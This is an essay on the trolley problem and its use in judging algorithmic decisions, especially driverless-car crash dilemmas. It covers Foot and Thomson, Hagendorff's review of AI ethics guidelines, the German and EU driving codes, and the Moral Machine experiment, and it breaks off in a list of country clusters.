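# Trolley Problems and Algorithmic Decisions: Should Machines Be Judged Against Humans?

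## The trolley problem, algorithmic decisions and the human baseline

The trolley problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about why most people think it is permissible to kill one person to save five in some imagined cases but wrong in others. People also use the name for any single case in which someone has to choose who will be harmed. In this looser sense, it has become the best-known way of asking how a machine should decide, and in particular how a driverless car should crash. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether it is a good way of asking, partly because of a closely related question, which is whether the machine does the job better than the people who did it before.

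### The tram driver and the judge

The case comes from *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), an article in which the British philosopher Philippa Foot compares two stories. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram cannot stop it but can choose between two narrow tracks. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track he takes will die. In the second, rioters threaten to kill five hostages unless a judge produces the culprit for a certain crime. The judge does not know who did it, and he can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both stories, five people can be saved at the expense of one, but Foot expected her readers to say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, and to be appalled at the idea of framing an innocent man.

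Ladd (2021), in *Voitures autonomes, dilemmes moraux et éclipse du politique*, argues that the tram case is not strictly a moral dilemma and that Foot never meant it as one. Foot wanted to know why the driver's choice does not justify the judge's. Similarly, Lillehammer writes in *The Trolley Problem*, a 2023 collection of essays, that in the later academic literature the problem proper arises only when one compares two cases with equal harm and finds that most people judge them differently.

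One possible explanation is the doctrine of double effect, an old Catholic principle that a person may sometimes cause a harm he foresees, even where it would be wrong to aim at it. The driver foresees a death but does not need it. If the man on the track saved himself by clinging to a foothold in the tunnel wall, the driver would not get out and kill him with a crowbar. The judge, however, needs his victim to die, so if the hanging failed he would have to find another way to kill him.

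Foot had once found arguments of this sort conclusive, but by 1967 she preferred an explanation based on two kinds of duty. Negative duties are duties to refrain from injuring people, and positive duties are duties to aid them, which are generally less strict. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so his negative duties conflict and he should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to injure someone in order to aid others, and the duty to aid does not justify that. Likewise, Foot observed, a parent may not commit murder to feed starving children. Her account also fits a pair of medical cases. Doctors may withhold a scarce drug from one patient who needs the whole supply if five others need only a fifth of it each, because the choice is between duties to aid, but they may not kill a man to make a life-saving serum from his body.

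### The bystander and the footbridge

Judith Jarvis Thomson, the American philosopher who named the problem, compared the driver with a surgeon in *The Trolley Problem* (1985). The surgeon has five dying patients and could save them all by cutting up a healthy young man for his organs. Everybody Thomson asked agreed that the driver may turn the trolley and that the surgeon may not operate. Foot's answer explains this difference, because the surgeon must choose between killing one and letting five die, while the driver must choose between killing one and killing five. But Thomson also found a case that Foot's answer does not fit.

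Now suppose the driver has fainted and you are a bystander near a switch. If you throw it, the trolley will turn onto a side track and kill one workman. If you leave it alone, you will kill nobody but let five people die. On Foot's reasoning, you are in the same position as the surgeon and must not throw the switch. Thomson thought that you may throw it. If she was right, the principle that killing one is worse than letting five die cannot be what forbids the surgeon to operate.

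Thomson's footbridge case leads to the opposite judgment. The trolley is heading for five workmen, you are on a bridge over the track, and the only thing heavy enough to stop it is a very large man leaning over the railing beside you, whom you could topple with a little shove. Everyone Thomson asked said you may not push him, although pushing him, like turning the trolley at the switch, would kill one person and save five.

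Thomson argued that using someone as a tool does not explain the moral difference between pushing the large man and turning the trolley either. The pusher needs the large man to stop the trolley, whereas the bystander would still save the five by turning it if the workman vanished. Thomson then imagined a side track that loops back to the main line, so that the trolley would reach the five from the other direction unless the one man's body stopped it. The bystander now needs him, but she argued that a few extra yards of rail can hardly make a major moral difference.

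Thomson proposed that the bystander may turn the trolley because he meets two conditions. He makes something that already threatens five people threaten one person instead, and turning a trolley does not in itself violate anybody's rights. Toppling a man off a bridge fails the second condition because it violates his rights, even if he lands unhurt. The surgeon fails the first because organ failure threatens his patients, and he would create a new threat by cutting into someone who was not in danger. The conditions sort the cases neatly, but Thomson conceded that she could not see clearly why morality should contain this particular exemption. As Lillehammer recounts, she later denied that the bystander may throw the switch, and philosophers still argue about whether she should have changed her mind.

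Larger samples also show the contrast between switch and footbridge, but with much less agreement than Thomson found. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from a 2020 poll answered by more than 1,700 philosophers, 63% favoured throwing the switch and 13% opposed it, while 22% would push on the footbridge and 56% would not. Many of the rest gave some other answer. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) put the switch, loop and footbridge cases to 70,000 website visitors. Averaged across countries, 81% would sacrifice one person in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case.

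These visitors were volunteers, and about a third of them were young, college-educated men, so the 51% is a poor guide to what any country's population thinks about pushing someone off the footbridge. The ordering is more reliable because it held in all 42 countries. It also matters to anyone who hopes to write moral judgement into software, because many people answer the switch and footbridge cases differently, while a rule that only counts deaths gives the same answer to both.

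### How the cases reached driverless cars

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines' own decisions morally acceptable. Its link with the trolley problem is older than the driverless car industry. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, cites a 1996 example from Frances Kamm, a leading writer on the trolley problem. She imagined a self-driving ambulance whose makers had to decide in advance whether to program it to rush dying patients to hospital even if that meant hitting pedestrians. In 2009, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen suggested in *Moral Machines* that driverless trains might be among the first machines to face something like the basic trolley case. Patrick Lin, in one of the earliest philosophical papers on self-driving cars, thought that the cars might bring the thought experiment into the real world.

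Newspapers took up the idea around 2015. That year, The Washington Post ran a headline about driverless cars "colliding with the creepy trolley problem". More coverage followed the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which members of the public decided whom a self-driving car should kill.

The comparison caught on because a human driver whose brakes fail reacts mostly by reflex, while the people who write a car's software have months to think about what it should do. Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem* says that in everyday driving, people make such decisions by instinct and temperament, but whoever programs a machine to make them has to be explicit.

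In debates about self-driving vehicles, however, the usual example is now a crash dilemma, a trolley-style case in which a vehicle cannot avoid harm and the only choice is whom it harms, such as three grandfathers on the left or four toddlers on the right. The example is no longer compared with the surgeon and footbridge cases, and the question has become which option to take. Nyholm reports Kamm's complaint that many of these examples miss the issue she and her colleagues were working on, which was when, and by what means, it is permissible to kill some innocent people in order to save others. A crash dilemma can still be worth thinking about, but Foot and Thomson's work does not provide ready answers to it.

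### Algorithmic decisions and what to measure them against

An algorithmic decision is one that a computer procedure makes, or largely settles, in place of a person's judgement. A car that swerves on its own is making one, but most are more mundane, such as the refusal of an online credit card application within seconds. The definition includes "largely" because a bank clerk who signs off whatever the scoring software recommends contributes little to the decision.

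Companies and public bodies have tried to steer decisions of this kind by publishing AI ethics guidelines, which are lists of principles, usually non-binding, for building and using AI. A familiar example is the web page where a retailer promises "fair, transparent and accountable" AI. These guidelines generally contain little about trolley cases.

The human baseline is the human performance to which we compare a machine's decisions. For example, an email filter might send one genuine message in a hundred to the spam folder. Whether that is good depends on how many genuine messages a busy assistant sorting the same inbox by hand would throw out. If the assistant would throw out three in a hundred, the filter is an improvement, even if its mistakes are annoying.

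### Two questions that often run together

Writers on driverless cars slide easily between asking what a machine should do when every option harms someone and asking whether it decides better than the person it replaces. Lin opens *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* by requiring that the cars match or beat human decision-making, then goes straight on to decisions that seem to call for a sense of ethics, which is hard to reduce to an algorithm. Both concerns are reasonable, but they need different evidence. Crash records can show whether a car is safer than a human driver, but no number of them can show whom it should spare when every option harms someone.

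Two early deaths show how real crashes can differ from trolley problems. In 2016 a man died when his Tesla, in "autopilot" mode, hit a white truck that its sensors had failed to pick out against a bright sky. In 2018 an experimental Uber car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. Neither car was choosing between victims. The natural question about both crashes is whether an attentive human driver would have avoided them.

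A driverless car can choose badly in a dilemma and still be much safer than human drivers overall. Suppose that human drivers in some region kill 100 people a year, and that driverless cars making all the same journeys would kill 15 a year in ordinary crashes. Suppose also that once a year a driverless car faces a dilemma, with five people ahead and one to the side, and a badly written rule makes it carry straight on and kill the five. Almost anyone would call that the wrong choice, and a human driver might well have made a better one. The cars would still kill 20 people a year instead of 100. Correcting the rule would save four more lives a year, while going back to human drivers would lead to 80 more deaths a year. A car could also choose correctly in every dilemma but kill more people than human drivers do because it brakes too late in the rain.

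Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, the researchers who did most to publicise crash dilemmas, still treat saving lives as the leading aim. In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, they point to the German ethics code for automated driving, which makes better safety for all road users the technology's primary purpose. But the arithmetic above treats every death as interchangeable. If most of the 100 dead had been motorists and nearly all of the 20 were cyclists, many people would object to the new arrangement despite the lower total.

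Disagreements of this sort have produced four main views:

- Machines need answers to crash dilemmas, because a car that meets one will do something, and its makers should have thought about what.
- The real moral question in driving is how cars share out risk among the people around them on ordinary journeys.
- The fair way to judge a machine is to compare it with the humans it replaces.
- Doing better than those humans is not enough, since a machine may still owe people something that a lower accident rate does not supply.

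A person can hold more than one of these views. A regulator could refuse to license any car that is less safe than human drivers and also insist on knowing how much room the car leaves a cyclist when it overtakes. The views clash directly only if someone thinks the comparison with humans settles the whole matter, which the last view denies. Even the disagreement between people who focus on dilemmas and people who focus on risk is partly about words. Iyad Rahwan, one of the Moral Machine's creators, told Prospect that the trolley problem is an abstraction that stands for trade-offs in general. His example was a car's position in its lane, which shifts danger between cyclists, pedestrians and the car's own passengers.

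## What AI ethics guidelines leave out, and why

The claim that AI ethics guidelines contain little about trolley cases comes from *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020). Hagendorff compared 22 guidelines, recorded which issues each one covered, and listed issues he thought were missing. The preprint (Hagendorff, 2019) covered 21 guidelines, so its totals differ slightly. For the published version, he added the AI Now Institute's 2019 report.

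| Issue | Preprint (of 21) | Published version (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 17 | 18 |
| Fairness, non-discrimination and justice | 17 | 18 |
| Accountability | 17 | 17 |
| Transparency | 15 | 16 |
| Safety and cybersecurity | 15 | 16 |
| Common good, sustainability and well-being | 15 | 16 |
| Human oversight, control and auditing | 12 | 12 |
| Specific fields, such as health or mobility | 7 | 8 |

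Hagendorff counted an issue only if a guideline discussed it in at least one paragraph, except in guidelines so short that they consist entirely of brief mentions. Microsoft's principles were 75 words long, while those of the IEEE, an engineers' association, were about 108,000, so one word from Microsoft could count as much as a chapter from the IEEE. Four of the 22 documents are AI Now's reports, and two are successive editions of the IEEE's principles. The totals are a fair guide to which issues come up often, but a difference of one or two means very little.

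Hagendorff lists about ten topics missing from AI ethics guidelines and gives one sentence to each of the two that matter here. He writes that the guidelines pay little attention to "the rather popular trolley problems" and their "alleged relation" to the ethics of self-driving cars. He adds that no guideline deals in detail with "the obvious question" of where algorithmic decision-making is superior or inferior to human decision routines. His adjectives suggest that the second gap bothered him more.

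His table has no row for either topic, so no count supports "little attention." A reader cannot tell whether none of the guidelines mentioned trolley problems or three mentioned them briefly. The statement about human decision routines is more definite because it covers every guideline in the sample, but with the qualifier "in detail," some guidelines could still mention those routines briefly.

The second omission is odd given that 12 of the guidelines discuss human oversight, control or auditing. Suppose a benefits office uses software to flag fraudulent claims, and an official has to approve each flag before anyone loses money. Her approval protects claimants if she catches the software's mistakes, but the office would do better without her if she mostly overrules it when it is right. Researchers have studied which of these happens with judges and doctors. Calling for oversight without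 raising this question means assuming that the human helps. Not all 12 guidelines need rely on that assumption, since the category also includes audits, which may not involve intervening in individual decisions.

### How the selection shaped the finding

Hagendorff searched Google, Google Scholar and four academic databases for phrases such as "AI ethics" and "AI guidelines", and followed every link in the first 25 results. He also checked the references of what he found, and took three more guidelines from an inventory kept by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation. He kept only documents in English that were no more than five years old. He excluded those that concerned only one country, except for texts that he took to represent the EU, the United States and China. He also excluded most company policies, documents about robotics, big data or algorithms instead of AI, and those that covered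 only particular aspects of AI ethics. He gave most weight to whether the authors visibly intended to map the whole field.

These rules are sensible for an overview, but they exclude the documents in which trolley problems are most likely to appear. A committee writing rules for driverless cars has to consider crashes, while one writing principles for all of AI, from credit scoring to translation, could easily finish without thinking about them. Hagendorff acknowledges part of this limitation, noting that his list lacks issues connected with robotics because he left out robot ethics guidelines.

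The selection rules also affect the other omission. Whether an algorithm does better than a person depends on the task, so we would expect to find the comparison in documents about a single task. By the time Hagendorff wrote, at least one official code had made this comparison a condition for putting driverless cars on the road. The code was recent enough and available in English, but it came from one country's transport ministry and dealt with one technology. His sentence about human decision routines therefore applies to general guidelines, but not to every AI ethics document published by 2019.

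### Codes written for driving

The code came from the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which the transport minister appointed in 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired the fourteen-member commission, which included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. One of its five working groups dealt only with situations of unavoidable harm. The commission's 20 rules appeared in the Federal Ministry of Transport and Digital Infrastructure's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). According to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, the government adopted a plan to implement them that August.

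Under rule 2, the state may license automated driving only if it can be expected to at least reduce harm compared with human driving, which the commission calls a "positive balance of risks". If the balance is positive, then under rule 3 the unavoidable remaining risks are no reason to keep the cars off the road. Under rule 6, introducing more automated systems may even be ethically required if this would limit damage. Some summaries make this sound stronger. iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, lists among the key findings that automated driving is an ethical imperative if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers do. The commission wrote only "may be", and in the same rule it called a legal duty to use fully automated transport ethically questionable.

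The commission first demands that engineers prevent crash dilemmas, for example with better brakes and sensors, defensive driving, or limits on where the cars may go. When a dangerous situation arises anyway, the car must put human life before animals and property. The commission saw that this rule could go wrong, since damage to property might cause an oil spill from a tanker or a power cut across a large city. It kept the rule because following it was technically feasible and would probably prevent the most harm in most cases.

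Under Rule 9, a car in an unavoidable accident may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. TUM asked Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, about a choice between a child and an older person in *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview headlined "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". Rule 8 explains part of the reasoning. A human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully under German law but is not necessarily culpable, because a court can look back at the circumstances. A programmer has to decide in advance and in general terms, and the commission doubted that anyone could turn a court's retrospective judgments into code.

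The commission also discussed the trolley problem, which it traced in law to a 1951 article by the German jurist Hans Welzel, sixteen years before Foot's. Its Rule 9 forbids offsetting victims against one another but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. These two positions are hard to reconcile. The commission defends them on the grounds that the programmer does not know who the victims will be. Suppose that a rule of steering towards the smaller group lowers every road user's yearly risk of death from five in 100,000 to four. Every road user then has a reason to want the rule, including those it will eventually kill, much as everyone can have a reason to want a vaccine that harms a few people. The argument works only if the rule lowers everyone's risk equally, and it might not do so for someone who always cycles alone.

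The commission did not think this allowed a car to sacrifice one person for several others in an emergency. It followed a 2006 judgment of Germany's constitutional court on the Aviation Security Act, which had permitted the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims. When several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many will survive, the commission thought it reasonable to ask for the option that kills the fewest, but it said it had reached no full consensus and recommended further study.

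Three years later, an expert group appointed by the European Commission addressed the same issues in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). The first of its 20 recommendations is that makers must ensure their vehicles at least do not increase physical harm compared with a properly calculated benchmark based on conventional driving. Every new model and every update must meet this test separately, so a company cannot average a dangerous release with safer ones. It also cannot offset extra injuries with cleaner air or shorter traffic jams.

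The group also added a condition that the German rule lacks, which is that no category of road user, such as pedestrians or motorcyclists, may end up at greater risk than under the benchmark. Suppose driverless cars cut yearly deaths from 100 to 20, as in the earlier example, but deaths among cyclists rise from ten to 18. On the most natural reading of the German rule, the balance of risks is still positive. The European recommendation would not allow this outcome, because eight more cyclists would die each year.

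Bonnefon and colleagues treat a crash dilemma as an extreme case of managing risk. They note that it may be hard to say when ordinary driving becomes a dilemma, and they do not try to specify the right outcome for each dilemma. They consider the car's behaviour acceptable by default if it followed the report's ethical and legal principles throughout the sequence that led to the crash, and if no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. A car that sped towards a crossing would fail this test no matter whom it then chose to hit.

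Both matters that Hagendorff found missing appear in these two codes, although neither code contains quite what he asked for. They require machines to beat human driving, but they don't set out where machines already do so and where they do not. The European group explains that such an account is hard to give because serious crashes are rare, and because people tend to use partly automated functions on motorways, where collision rates are low anyway. A new automated car may also owe some of its good record to safety equipment that any new car has. Both codes are also vague about which human driver sets the benchmark, a question that the binding vehicle rules of 2026 address.

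### Possible explanations

Hagendorff does not explain why the general guidelines neglect trolley problems or the comparison with humans. He explains some other patterns in his table, but applying those explanations to these two gaps would be a stretch.

Hagendorff observes that guidelines most often mention issues for which engineers have developed, or could develop, a technical solution, such as encryption for privacy and bias-testing software for fairness. He uses this to explain what the guidelines include. Applying it to the two omissions, rules for crashes and comparisons with human error rates, is an inference, and it does not fit them well. A crash rule is easy enough to write in code, but there is no agreement on what the rule should be. Comparing error rates is even more obviously a technical job, so if guideline writers simply favoured whatever they could measure, it should be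 among the issues mentioned most often. The explanation also does not easily account for the 16 guidelines that discuss the common good, sustainability and well-being, which no software tool can supply.

Perhaps the guideline writers thought crash dilemmas were unrealistic. This, too, is an inference, although Hagendorff says something similar about other topics. He finds it defensible to omit machine consciousness and artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people in every area) because he considered both purely speculative in 2020. He also suggests that guidelines leave out general intelligence because most of their writers come from computer science, not philosophy. He does not group trolley problems with these topics, but his word "alleged" shows that he had doubts about them.

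There is some evidence that dilemmas are rare. Wei and Zhou (2022), in *AI Ethics Issues in Real World*, classified 150 incidents from a database of AI failures between 2010 and 2021, 17 of them in automated driving. They classified the problems in those 17 as either threats to physical safety or poor performance. But a case in which a car chose between two victims would probably also have been classified under physical safety, so the categories could not have revealed a dilemma. In any case, the European group wrote a recommendation about dilemmas even though it calls them rare and not the most urgent issue.

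This explanation does not account for the second omission. The question of whether a machine does better than a person comes up whenever one replaces the other. It even comes up in the incident data, where Wei and Zhou mention crime-prediction software that reportedly did worse than untrained people.

A more convincing explanation is that broad principles leave little room for specific fields. Hagendorff complains that guidelines set out overarching principles and that ethics therefore operates "at a maximum distance" from the practices it is meant to govern. He offers this as a reason why guidelines have so little effect, so using it to explain the omissions is again an inference. But it accounts for both omissions. Trolley problems in AI are mostly about vehicles, and a comparison with humans that holds for reading X-rays may not hold for granting bail. Only 8 of the 22 guidelines discuss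 specific fields, and when the German and European groups had only one field to consider, they addressed both topics. Length cannot fully explain the omissions, because the IEEE's 108,000 words could have included a chapter on either topic.

Hagendorff's data give little support to the idea that guideline writers avoided comparing algorithms with people because the results could favour automation and make it harder to insist on human oversight. He does not suggest this himself. Eight of the 22 documents come from what he classes as industry, including Google, Microsoft and IBM, which sell AI and would gain from a favourable comparison, yet they did not supply a detailed one either. Perhaps they feared an unfavourable result, or did not want to publish a standard that others could hold them to. The second possibility fits Hagendorff's view that companies use ethical guidelines to persuade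 legislators that they need no new laws, since a promise to be fair is much harder to check than a promise to make fewer mistakes than a loan officer. But commercial self-interest could explain either publishing a favourable comparison or omitting one, so it explains little, and nobody in these studies asked the writers for their reasons.

The details of my ranking are easy to dispute, but the evidence suggests that the omissions come mainly from the guidelines' breadth and partly from Hagendorff's rules for choosing his sample.

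How much the gaps matter also depends on whether anyone acts on guidelines. Hagendorff cites an experiment in which McNamara and colleagues asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to make work-related ethical decisions. Participants who saw the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics did not answer significantly differently from those who did not. The experiment tested a general code for computing professionals, not an AI guideline, but it gives little reason to think that adding trolley problems to a guideline would have changed how anyone builds a car. A licensing condition, like the one in the German rules, could do so because a company that fails to meet it cannot sell the car.

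### Whether the gaps remain

Later reviews help less than one might hope because most of them look for what guidelines share. *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* points out that scholars who faced a confusing number of guidelines tried to extract common ground or minimum requirements from them. The best example is Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, who mapped 84 documents and found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (the duty to do no harm), responsibility and privacy. The documents included the German commission's report, but its rules on dilemmas and human driving are not among the five principles because hardly any other document shared them. A review of this kind could include a dozen more driving codes and still report the same five principles.

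Some accounts of Hagendorff's own work also leave out the two omissions. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) builds on his review and summarises its findings about missing topics as the lack of diversity in the AI community, political abuse and artificial general intelligence, but mentions neither trolley problems nor the comparison with humans. This shows what later researchers found interesting, but it is very little evidence of whether newer guidelines have filled the gaps.

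Among the newer texts, Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models does use a human benchmark, the conduct of a good professional. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, the broadest of the general texts, says that as a rule people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. It does not explain how this would apply to a car that is about to crash, when handing the decision back to a person may be impossible. In one simulator study that Bonnefon and colleagues cite, the automated system failed just before a curve, leaving drivers two seconds to react, and none of them kept the car on the road.

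## The view that machines need answers to crash dilemmas

People who think that machines need answers to crash dilemmas hold a car's makers responsible for what the car does in one, because its software determines that in advance, whether or not anyone at the company considered the case. They need not believe that such dilemmas are common or that they matter more than good brakes.

### Why leaving the choice open is still a choice

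In 2014 the philosopher Jason Millar described a dilemma from the passenger's point of view. You are riding in a driverless car towards a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road when a child trips and falls in front of the entrance. The car can hit the child, or it can swerve into the wall and kill you. Millar asked how the car should react and who should decide, because he doubted that engineers had the moral authority to make what amounts to an end-of-life decision for somebody else. When the Open Roboethics Initiative polled its readers online about the case, 64% wanted the car to hit the child. The readers clearly shared Millar's doubt, as only 12% thought the manufacturer should decide, against 44% for the passenger and 33% for lawmakers. However, a reader poll is a poor guide to public opinion.

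A manufacturer might hope to stay out of the matter by programming nothing. Lin shows why this fails with a car that can swerve left into a girl of eight, swerve right into a woman of eighty, or carry straight on and kill both. A car with no rule for the case carries straight on, which is the worst of the three. A car that picks a side at random saves one life, but Lin finds this troubling too, since there may be reasons to prefer one side and the maker has declined to consider them. (The obvious reason, age, is one that the IEEE's code of ethics tells engineers to disregard.)

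A rule written for an ordinary purpose can also settle a dilemma. In another of Lin's examples, a car has stopped to let children cross when it detects a truck about to hit it from behind. Its makers have sensibly programmed it to avoid rear-end collisions whenever it can do so safely, so it turns right, and the truck drives through the gap and kills two of the children. Nobody at the company decided that sparing a passenger from whiplash was worth two children's lives, but the rule led to that result. A driver who did the same in a panic would probably escape prosecution, but Lin thinks people would judge the programmer more severely.

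In their essay on the bull bar, Bonnefon and colleagues borrow the term "implicit ethical agent" for a car built only to avoid crashes. Such a car cannot rank one kind of harm against another, so it has no basis for choosing when every path ends in casualties.

The answer can be a simple rule. *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Lawlor, 2021) argues that a car should not swerve to avoid a person or vehicle in its path unless it can do so without putting others at risk. Lawlor thinks this holds even if it would be right to turn the trolley. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) describes a more elaborate proposal by the philosopher Derek Leben. Leben's car would compare everyone's chances of survival under each option and choose the option where the lowest chance is highest. Suppose that swerving would leave two people with survival chances of 90%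 and 10%, and braking would leave them with 50% and 40%. The car would brake, although swerving would save slightly more lives on average.

Supporters of this view usually accept that dilemmas are rare. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, argue that even unlikely events are bound to happen once millions of driverless cars are on the road. If a car met a dilemma once in 10,000 years of ordinary driving, a fleet of ten million would meet about 1,000 a year. The 10,000-year figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, point out that drivers who die in crashes cannot report whether they faced a dilemma, and that survivors may not have noticed one.

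The fleet argument shows that some dilemmas will probably occur, but it doesn't establish how much effort a company should put into them. Bonnefon and colleagues add that software must include a rule even for situations that never arise. This is more convincing for a rule that is easy to develop, like Lawlor's, than for one that would take years of research.

### What simple cases are for

Lin defends crash dilemmas against the many critics who find them too artificial to be useful. He compares them to an experiment in which scientists send spiders into space to see how weak gravity affects their webs. It would be silly to object that no spiders live in space, because the scientists want to test the effect of changing one condition.

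Keeling, who offers the fullest defence of trolley cases, prefers a comparison with the ideal gas law, PV = nRT. The law relates a gas's pressure (P), volume (V) and temperature (T) to its amount (n), with R as a constant. It describes particles that take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, but engineers can use the law to predict roughly how much the pressure will rise when they heat a real gas in a sealed tank. Keeling hopes idealised crashes can likewise reveal how one property of an action affects whether the action is permissible, even if no car ever meets such a crash.

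Keeling uses a crash dilemma to test the claim that avoiding harm is all that matters. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A driverless car can brake, and the motorcyclist will hit and kill the pedestrians, or it can accelerate into him, killing him but deflecting the skid. If the amount of harm were all that mattered, the car would have to kill the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake, and concludes that the difference between killing people and letting them die also matters. Readers who would have the car accelerate can reject this conclusion, but they then have to accept cars that ram people for the greater good.

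The outcome of each action is known in a trolley case, but real cars have to act on probabilities. Keeling's answer depends on the standard model of decisions under risk, in which the car multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action and picks the highest total. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a pedestrian will step off the kerb. Driving on scores −100 if she does and 0 if she does not, so its total is −10. Braking hard jolts the passengers and scores −2 either way, so the car brakes. Sensors can supply the 10%, but somebody has to decide that hitting a pedestrian is fifty times as bad as a jolt. Keeling thinks trolley cases help with that decision by showing which properties of an outcome the scores should reflect.

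Keeling wants philosophers to work out what makes an action right in a crash, and engineers to take this into account when they design the car. He does not want anyone to program cars with a list of solved trolley cases. Similarly, a utilitarian can believe that the best action is the one with the best consequences without advising people to calculate consequences constantly. Keeling concedes that proposals like Leben's assume the car knows how many people are involved and how likely each is to survive. He also concedes that they require explicit rules, while much of the relevant software learns from data.

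This makes trolley cases easier to defend, but it also narrows their use. The gas comparison also has a weakness, because a physicist can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal law, but nobody can measure how far our judgement of a simplified case will mislead us about a complicated one.

### Approving of a car and buying it

Bonnefon and colleagues wanted to know which answers the public would accept. Between June and November 2015, they ran six online surveys, each with 182 to 451 American participants. They recruited the participants through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid them 25 cents each.

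In the first survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of lives at stake. In one version of the third survey, participants imagined a family member beside them in the car. They still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the morality scale, but the median likelihood of buying a car that minimised casualties was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for one that always protected its passengers.

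The fourth survey produced the same pattern by another method. Participants divided 100 points among several algorithms three times, first by how moral the algorithms were, then by how comfortable participants would be with other people's cars using them, and finally by how likely participants would be to buy cars that used them. An algorithm that killed its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars and 33 for use in participants' own.

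Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. People agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised casualties, but each has a reason to ride in a car that doesn't. Governments often deal with such problems by making the cooperative choice compulsory, as some do with childhood vaccination. In the fifth survey, however, average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint in every scenario. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one that the government required to minimise casualties. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that such a law might cause more deaths than it prevented, because people would put off buying cars that were safer in every other respect.

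Nobody in these surveys bought anything, and reading about their own death, perhaps with their child in the next seat, probably made respondents less interested in buying a car. The researchers also warned that they had measured opinion at the beginning of a public debate and that the gap might not last. The surveys are better evidence for the narrower point that a company deciding alone has a commercial reason to protect its customers first, which gives pedestrians a reason to want somebody else involved.

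### The Moral Machine

The same three researchers then joined Awad and others to build the Moral Machine, a website that let them compare many considerations at once. From June 2016, visitors saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve. Each option killed a different group of one to five characters. By December 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions.

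A session consisted of 13 scenarios. Two focused on each of six attributes: species, number, age, social status, fitness and gender. The thirteenth was entirely random. Throughout the session, the software also varied whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether that group were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

Starting with the strongest preference, visitors spared humans over pets, more characters over fewer, the young over the old, people crossing legally over jaywalkers, people of higher status over people of lower status, the fit over the large, women over men, and pedestrians over passengers. Their weakest preference was for staying on course, with an effect of 0.06, compared with 0.49 for age.

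These figures are average marginal component effects (AMCEs). An AMCE is the average change in a character's chance of being spared when one attribute, such as age, changes. The table shows 400 invented choices between a young group and an old one.

| Crossing signals | Choices | Young spared | Old spared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 160 (80%) | 40 (20%) | 0.60 |
| Young on green, old on red | 100 | 90 (90%) | 10 (10%) | 0.80 |
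| Young on red, old on green | 100 | 55 (55%) | 45 (45%) | 0.10 |

The calculation subtracts, in each row, the share of choices that spared the old from the share that spared the young, then averages the three differences with equal weight: (0.60 + 0.80 + 0.10) ÷ 3 = 0.50. Pooling all 400 choices would give 0.525 instead, because crossings without signals came up twice as often as each of the other two types. The real website also showed scenarios without signals more often, so Awad and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this.

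One of the two groups always dies, so an AMCE of 0.50 would mean that people spared the young in 75% of choices and the old in 25%. The actual figure of 0.49 means that visitors spared the younger group about three times in four, while 0.06 means a split of 53 to 47. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), who gave the same scenarios to language models in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, explain that the scale runs from −1 to 1. A negative figure for age would mean that people preferred to spare the old.

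The average of 0.50 does not show that people barely favour the young in the third row of the table. It also does not show how many people share the preference. If half the visitors always spared the young and the other half tossed a coin, the AMCE would still be 0.50.

The effect sizes also depend on how the scenarios were designed. In the main results, an age scenario always set younger characters against older ones. Awad and colleagues expected that adding scenarios with similar groups on both sides would halve the effects for age, gender, fitness, status and species but leave the effect for the number of lives unchanged. Saving more lives would then probably have the largest effect. They left such scenarios out of the main results because including them would have made the nine attributes harder to compare.

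To compare countries, the researchers calculated the nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, then grouped countries with similar results. They found three clusters:

- Western: North America and much of Europe.
- Eastern: countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
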